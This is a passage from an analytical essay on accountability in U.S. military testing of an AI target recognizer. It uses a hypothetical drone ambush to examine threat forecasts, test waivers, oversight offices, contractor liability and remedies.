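In use, misses are harder to notice than false alarms because a tank that the recognizer misses leaves no mark on the screen. To find misses, crews would have to review some footage in which the drone detected nothing, or compare that footage with reports from troops on the ground.

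A full test after every event would be impractical, because each test takes at least 74 passes and monthly releases alone would require at least 888 passes a year. A much shorter check can still catch a large rise in the recognizer's failure rate. Suppose testers fly five passes over a copy of the new net and order a full test if the recognizer fails in two or more. They will order the test about 91 percent of the time if the failure rate has jumped to 60 percent, and only about 1.5 percent of the time if it is still 4 percent and the test is unnecessary.

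The short check often misses moderate declines. At a failure rate of 20 percent, it would trigger the full test only about 26 percent of the time. It also depends on the copy, which nobody will have had time to validate. A failure with a rough copy is a good reason to investigate, but five successes may mean only that the copy was bad.

Someone outside the program should also be able to call for a test. Under the 2020 instruction, DOT&E reviews intelligence assessments of how the threat is advancing and judges whether they affect operational testing. A drone unchanged since 2032 could need a new test in 2036 because its opponents have changed, so DOT&E has a reason to keep it under oversight after its first operational tests. The office has kept some weapons on its oversight list for decades, including the Patriot air-defense missile, which the Army has repeatedly upgraded.

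According to DOT&E, its 2024 rules cover systems bought through every acquisition route, including a drone recognizer bought as software. But the office directly controls test plans only for programs on its list, and since the 2025 cuts it has had far fewer people to read threat assessments. If DOT&E approves a plan that already contains the triggers, the program is accountable for ignoring them even if nobody in the office has noticed the new nets.

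## Deciding who answers for a bound that was too weak

Suppose that in 2036 the drone flies over a valley and its recognizer reports no tanks. An American company drives in and loses several vehicles to a tank battalion hidden under new nets. The nets cover 45 percent of each tank's visible area, but the adversary bound allowed for only 30 percent. The soldiers would see a single failure, but an investigator would have at least five possible explanations, which would make different offices responsible.

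### Five failures that look alike afterward

The investigator could settle much of the question of who is responsible by comparing the date an American agency first reported the nets with the dates of the VOLT report, the test plan and any breach notice. If an agency first reported the nets in 2033 and a 2034 edition of the VOLT report omits them, the mistake may not have been in the forecast itself.

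| What went wrong | Record that would show it | Office whose duty failed |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast was reasonable but wrong | No agency had evidence of such nets, and the analysts gave their sources and their uncertainty | Possibly none; the analysts or validators if they skipped a check |
| The intelligence existed but was not in the report | An earlier intelligence report describes the nets | The program's intelligence analyst or the service intelligence center; the program manager if the program withheld details of the recognizer |
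| The threat was in the report but not in the test | The VOLT report describes the nets and the test plan leaves them out | The program manager and the operational test agency; DOT&E if it approved the plan |
| Someone waived the report or the test | The acquisition strategy or a waiver request | The official who granted the waiver, probably the milestone decision authority for a regulatory document |
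| The center reported a breach and nobody acted | A breach notice, with no upgrade, restriction or new test after it | The program manager if no board met; the requirements sponsor or service leaders if they refused an upgrade; the fielding commander if crews went on trusting the recognizer |

The Department of the Air Force requires its centers to produce "timely, accurate, and relevant" forecasts. It is fairer to ask whether a competent analyst with the same evidence could have reached the same estimate, because every wrong forecast would break the rule if it were read literally. The ambush alone can't show whether the estimate was reasonable. If the center gave a 20 percent chance that nets would exceed the limit by 2036, the opponent may have done the less likely thing.

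A long record is more revealing. Out of 50 forecasts at 20 percent, about 10 should come true. If the probabilities were correct and the forecasts independent, the chance of 20 or more coming true would be less than one in a thousand. A center with 20 could reasonably answer for that record even if it did nothing wrong in the case of the nets.

When the intelligence existed but never reached the report, the analyst isn't always at fault. The Air Force wants its program analysts to work with experts at every level of classification, but the analysts can see restricted material only if its owner agrees. An agency might withhold intelligence about the nets to protect the spy who supplied it. The National Space Intelligence Center must put U.S. Space Force programs in touch with the right intelligence producer for subjects outside the center's own field, so if a satellite program lacks a counter-AI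 assessment, the center could be at fault even though it would not have written the assessment.

When a threat in the intelligence report is left out of the test, more people could be responsible. In the Space Force, the program manager specifies the threats for testing, working with the intelligence analysts. In the Air Force, the analysts specify them with the program's chief developmental tester and the intelligence staff of the operational test agency. That agency must also identify any threats it needs beyond those in the master plan, so it can't blame the plan for a weak test.

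The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction on operational testing requires each test plan to list the test's limitations and their likely effect on the evaluation. If the nets were missing because nobody had made a copy in time, the plan should list that as a limitation, and whoever approved it accepted the gap knowingly. If the plan doesn't mention the gap, someone either forgot the nets or chose not to mention them.

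Some waivers are much easier to trace than others. The Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing* quotes an older rule under which programs on DOT&E oversight had to submit a VOLT report "unless specifically waived". The passage doesn't name the official who could grant the waiver, and the 2024 instruction has replaced the older rules on operational and live fire testing.

By contrast, the 2024 instruction sets out precisely how to waive a full-up live fire test, in which testers attack a complete, combat-loaded system. The program manager estimates what the test and its alternative would cost. The service's acquisition executive requests the waiver in writing, DOT&E certifies whether the alternative is adequate, and the Secretary of Defense decides and informs the congressional defense committees. An investigator could probably learn within a day who had accepted the risk, whereas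 the only record of a waived threat report may be an entry in the acquisition strategy.

The last failure in the table often begins before any breach. The program manager must work with the testers to set criteria that trigger a new evaluation while the system is in service. The instruction's examples are the passage of time and a substantial change in the operational environment, and a battalion under new nets would arguably be such a change. A program that never wrote its criteria had already neglected this duty when the notice arrived.

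The Space Force's February 2026 instruction also required the service to reassess a program's intelligence certification after a CIP breach. The April memorandum replaced the attachment that contained this rule, and the new text doesn't repeat it. A program could therefore stay certified after an opponent had passed the threshold considered in its certification.

Commanders who use a system also have duties. The Space Force's Combat Forces Command recommends whether to accept systems that depend on intelligence, and its intelligence staff must take future threats into account during fielding and sustainment. Such a command would struggle to argue that the threat was only the builders' concern.

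### A duty that everyone shares

The Air Force's instruction makes the entire enterprise that develops and buys its weapons "collectively responsible" for integrating intelligence into development, testing and acquisition. An attachment extends this duty from the heads of commands down to program managers, engineers and analysts. The objection is that a duty shared this widely can't be enforced on anyone, because after the ambush each office could truthfully say that others had the same job.

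The detailed duties partly support this objection. The instruction requires six sets of offices, in nearly the same words, to make sure that intelligence is integrated: the acquisition secretariats, the executives who oversee groups of programs, the intelligence staffs, the operating commands, the commands that buy and maintain equipment, and the operational testers. Its passage on threat analysis also says that program managers and commands lead the work, and then that the analysts lead it.

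A rule that requires several checkers could remove the protection it was meant to add if each checker relies on the others. To use invented figures, if six offices each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing that the nets were missing, all six would miss the problem less than 2 percent of the time. But if each office assumed that the others were looking, and its own chance fell to 10 percent, all six would miss it 53 percent of the time, slightly more often than a single office with a 50 percent chance.

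The wording has a sensible purpose, though. If only the intelligence analyst were responsible for the threat, an engineer could ignore it as somebody else's job. The Air Force also wants analysts to take part in the program's daily work, which requires cooperation from people who don't report to them. And the collective duty concerns the use of intelligence and doesn't cancel the instruction's specific duties, such as the centers' duty to monitor CIPs. An investigator could enforce those and treat the collective one as encouragement.

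The Air Force's instruction does not require any office to decide whether the bounds written into a particular test are still strong enough. The intelligence centers know about the opponent, the program offices know about the recognizer, and the testers know what they flew. Each could do its own job properly while the bounds went out of date.

### Should analysts answer for a wrong forecast?

It may seem natural to punish the people who underestimated the opponent. The usual reply is that analysts would protect themselves by inflating every threat. A simple model shows how strong the temptation would be. Let *u* be the blame an analyst receives for each percentage point by which an estimate is too low, and *o* the blame for each point by which it is too high. The analyst who wants the least expected blame will choose an estimate that the opponent has a probability *q* of staying within, where

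$$q=\frac{u}{u+o}$$

If both errors carry the same penalty, *q* is 50 percent, and the analyst gives a middle estimate. If the penalty for an underestimate is nine times as large, *q* is 90 percent. In that case, an analyst who expected nets to cover 30 percent of a tank, but saw a one-in-ten chance that they would cover more than 55 percent, would report 55 percent. The report would no longer contain the analyst's best judgment, although nobody would have lied.

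The missile gap of the late 1950s shows the danger of inflated estimates, because the agencies then considered it prudent to assume the worst. An inflated estimate might lead a drone's designers to add another sensor, which would reduce its flying time, or it might make the program too expensive to finish. Program managers would soon learn to discount the figures, each by a different amount, and they would discount honest warnings just as much.

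This reply is a convincing argument against punishing analysts for outcomes, but a much weaker one for leaving them alone. Analysts in program offices already face pressure in the other direction, from managers who would prefer a mild threat. Without knowing how a forecast turned out, a supervisor can identify an analyst who ignored a report, hid a disagreement or changed an estimate to please a manager. A center can also answer for its accuracy over many forecasts, provided that it loses credit for estimates that are too high as well as too low.

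### What holds each office to account now

Analysts answer mainly to their own profession, through its analytic standards and its channels for reporting bias, which include an ombuds office. Those channels protect an analyst whose manager has pressed them to soften an estimate, but they don't help with an honest mistake that everyone in the center shares, because nobody would think to complain.

Inspectors general can investigate misconduct and mismanagement from outside the office concerned. In 2015 analysts at US Central Command complained that their superiors were making intelligence on the war against the Islamic State look too favorable. In early 2017 the Department's inspector general reported that the evidence did not support the charge that senior officials had falsified intelligence, but criticized their management. An inquiry that long can correct an institution, but it comes too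 late for a unit relying on a weak estimate. By law, the Secretary can also stop an inspector general's inquiry on some grounds, including sensitive intelligence matters, though Congress must be notified.

GAO works for Congress and can compare many programs, so it is better placed than an inspector general to notice that threat reports arrive late everywhere. GAO can't order the Department to change, and one of its 2016 recommendations on threat support was still open in late 2025.

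DOT&E has the most direct view of a weak test. For programs on its list, it analyzes the data independently of the test agency. It must report to the Secretary and Congress before full production, but the report doesn't have to be favorable. DOT&E is also answerable for judging that a test was adequate. If it approved a plan without the nets even though the VOLT report described them, it would be reviewing its own mistake. Since 2025, it has also had far fewer people to catch such mistakes.

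Milestone decision authorities and requirements sponsors face few checks designed for this problem. A decision authority has to explain a bad decision to superiors, and perhaps to Congress, but may have moved to another post by then. Program managers change too. If each served three years, starting in 2027, the one who agreed to the bound would have left six years before the ambush in 2036. Fielding commanders are probably the easiest to find, because they were in charge during the ambush, but they may also be the least to blame if nobody told them the limit.

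Cancellation is the heaviest penalty. It's also the least precise, because it falls on everyone in the program, including those who warned about the threat. When Weinberger ended the Sergeant York, the Army lost its gun and Ford Aerospace lost its contract. Cancellation stops more money from going into an inadequate weapon, but it's unlikely for a drone that has been in service for four years, because units would need a replacement.

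### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can read the rules, GAO's public reports and the unclassified list of programs under DOT&E oversight. The list omits classified and sensitive programs, which DOT&E reports directly to decision authorities. Outsiders can't normally read a VOLT report, its CIPs or the limits in a detailed test plan, so they couldn't learn whether the center knew about the nets in 2033 or whether the testers had left them out. The public might know only that the drone missed the tanks, which fits all five explanations.

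Much of this secrecy is justified, because an opponent who knew the limits would know what to exceed. But the offices with the most to lose from disclosure also hold the evidence. Members of the defense committees and cleared investigators can see more, though they have to know what to ask for. Public audits also leave out detail. To keep its 2018 report on cyber tests unclassified, GAO omitted which weapons had which weaknesses.

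Courts may not be able to check either. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report contained military secrets, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading it. Decades later, relatives obtained the declassified report and said it described negligence and contained no real secrets. The case shows that a court can accept a secrecy claim without testing it, though not that most such claims are false.

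The Department could publish some facts without helping an opponent, such as the number of AI-enabled programs that have a validated threat report, the number that received waivers, and the average age of the reports. A reader still couldn't judge any one bound, but Congress and the press could see whether weak oversight was common.

### The company that built the recognizer

The soldiers' families might sue the manufacturer. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), service members generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service, so the company may be the only possible defendant. It would probably rely on the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

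David Boyle was a Marine helicopter copilot who survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Court held that state law can't make a manufacturer pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications
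- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the United States of dangers that it knew about and the government did not

The Court reasoned that the government should make the trade-offs in a military design, such as those between safety and combat performance. It also reasoned that if juries could hold manufacturers liable for those choices, the companies would raise their prices or refuse to build what the government wanted.

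A government-supplied threat specification fits the first condition only in part. The specifications in the drone's contract have to exceed the expected threat. Suppose they required the recognizer to miss no more than 4 percent of tanks with up to 40 percent of their visible area covered. If the families argued that the company should have designed for 60 percent, the company could answer that the government had considered the level of protection and chosen 40, which would be a strong defense.

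The company's defense would be weaker if the families argued that it had trained the model on too few images taken from above. The contract stated a result, and the company chose how to reach it. Government officials may never have looked at the training images, and nobody can write a specification for each of a model's weights. A federal appeals court held in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989) that rubber-stamping a design doesn't count as approving it, so the defense would be stronger if government engineers had reviewed the data and the training method in detail.

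Conformity is also harder to judge for a recognizer than for a hatch, because an inspector can see which way a hatch opens. A recognizer that is allowed to miss 4 percent of tanks can miss the ones in the valley and still conform, so the families would need results from many passes to show that it didn't, and those results are probably classified. In the ambush the nets covered 45 percent, which was beyond the contract's limit. If they had covered 35 percent, and the recognizer had missed a third of tanks covered that much in tests, the company would have lost this part of the defense.

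The duty to warn could matter most. If the company's own trials showed that misses rose sharply at 45 percent, it would have to tell the government. The Court included this condition because a company might otherwise withhold such knowledge to protect its contract. But the condition covers only what the company knows, so a cautious lawyer might advise against testing beyond 40 percent. The program could remove that incentive by requiring the company, in the contract, to run those trials and hand over the results.

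Under the defense, a vague requirement, such as resisting "realistic adversaries", leaves the company more exposed in court because the government hasn't specified much. A precise bound protects the company even if the government set it too low, and the government itself is usually immune, so lawsuits are unlikely to make the Department revise a weak bound. Vague bounds would still be a poor choice, because nobody can test them.

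The company can still be held responsible for its own conduct. The government can enforce the contract, and a company that knowingly misreported test results could face fraud claims. But the company usually can't be blamed for a weak opponent in operational tests, because rules quoted by the Defense Acquisition University bar contractors that helped develop a system from setting the criteria for evaluating it in those tests.

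### Remedies

The cheapest improvement would be a signed statement of the bound's basis and confidence. For the drone, part of it might read:

*Coverings on up to 30 percent of the visible area: analysts' estimate for 2042, 70 percent confidence, from two intelligence reports and one exercise. Opponent has the model: assumed, not estimated. Review by June 2034, or sooner if the threat module changes.*

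The intelligence validator would sign for the estimate, the program manager for how the program turned it into limits, and the test agency for the attacks it flew. An investigator could then tell a reasonable forecast from a careless one without relying on anyone's memory. Existing rules come close to this. The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction requires acquisition strategies to describe the threat and the remaining risk, and the Space Force's intelligence chief signs a memorandum on every requirement. Neither rule requires a confidence level for each limit.

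Signatures can become a formality, as the old threat reports often did, and signers might choose wording so cautious that it commits them to nothing. Including a number and a review date makes this harder, and a later reviewer can compare the number with what happened.

Having an independent team challenge the bound would address mistakes that the signers share. The program would give the bound to a team that had no part in writing it, ask how they would defeat the recognizer using methods outside its limits, and answer each suggestion in writing. The team would be most useful before the program writes its contract.

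The benefit of a second team depends on how independent it is. If each team has a 30 percent chance of missing an important attack and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9 percent. But suppose each team's overall chance is still 30 percent, and there is a 20 percent chance that the threat module causes both teams to miss the attack. Even if their other errors are independent, both would miss it about 21 percent of the time. The challengers should therefore start from the recognizer and published research, and read the threat module only after they have made their own list. They should also be free to suggest that a limit is too strict, or the challenge would become another source of inflation.

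DOT&E or DIA could organize such a team, but both have other work, and few people have both the clearances and the skill to attack a modern recognizer. A program that can't run a full challenge could still ask analysts at another service's center to spend a few days on the weakest field of the bound.

Neither remedy keeps the bound current, because that requires a named owner. The Space Force is closest to having one. Its intelligence chief settles disputes about what the intelligence means, senior intelligence officers sign the ranking of threats, and each action in the risk plans for systems entering service has an assigned officer. But the chief can settle a dispute only after someone raises it, and an officer assigned to a single action doesn't have to check whether the whole bound still holds.

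The requirements sponsor seems a better choice for the drone than the program manager or the intelligence center, because the sponsor represents the people who will rely on the drone and can ask for a modification. The program manager has the money and the engineers but also the strongest reason to leave the bound alone. The intelligence center will see the nets first but may not know what they do to the recognizer. The program manager would still have to supply test results, and the center would have to send its warnings directly to the sponsor.

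Responsibility for the bound should belong to a post, and each new holder should sign for the bound on arrival. Within, say, 30 days of a breach notice or a revised threat module, the holder would record that the bound stands, that it needs a new limit, or that commanders should stop relying on the test result until someone has checked it. The holder also needs the power to order a short test and to have the result sent to the units that fly the drone. Otherwise, the holder could be blamed for a weak bound while only being able to write memos about it.
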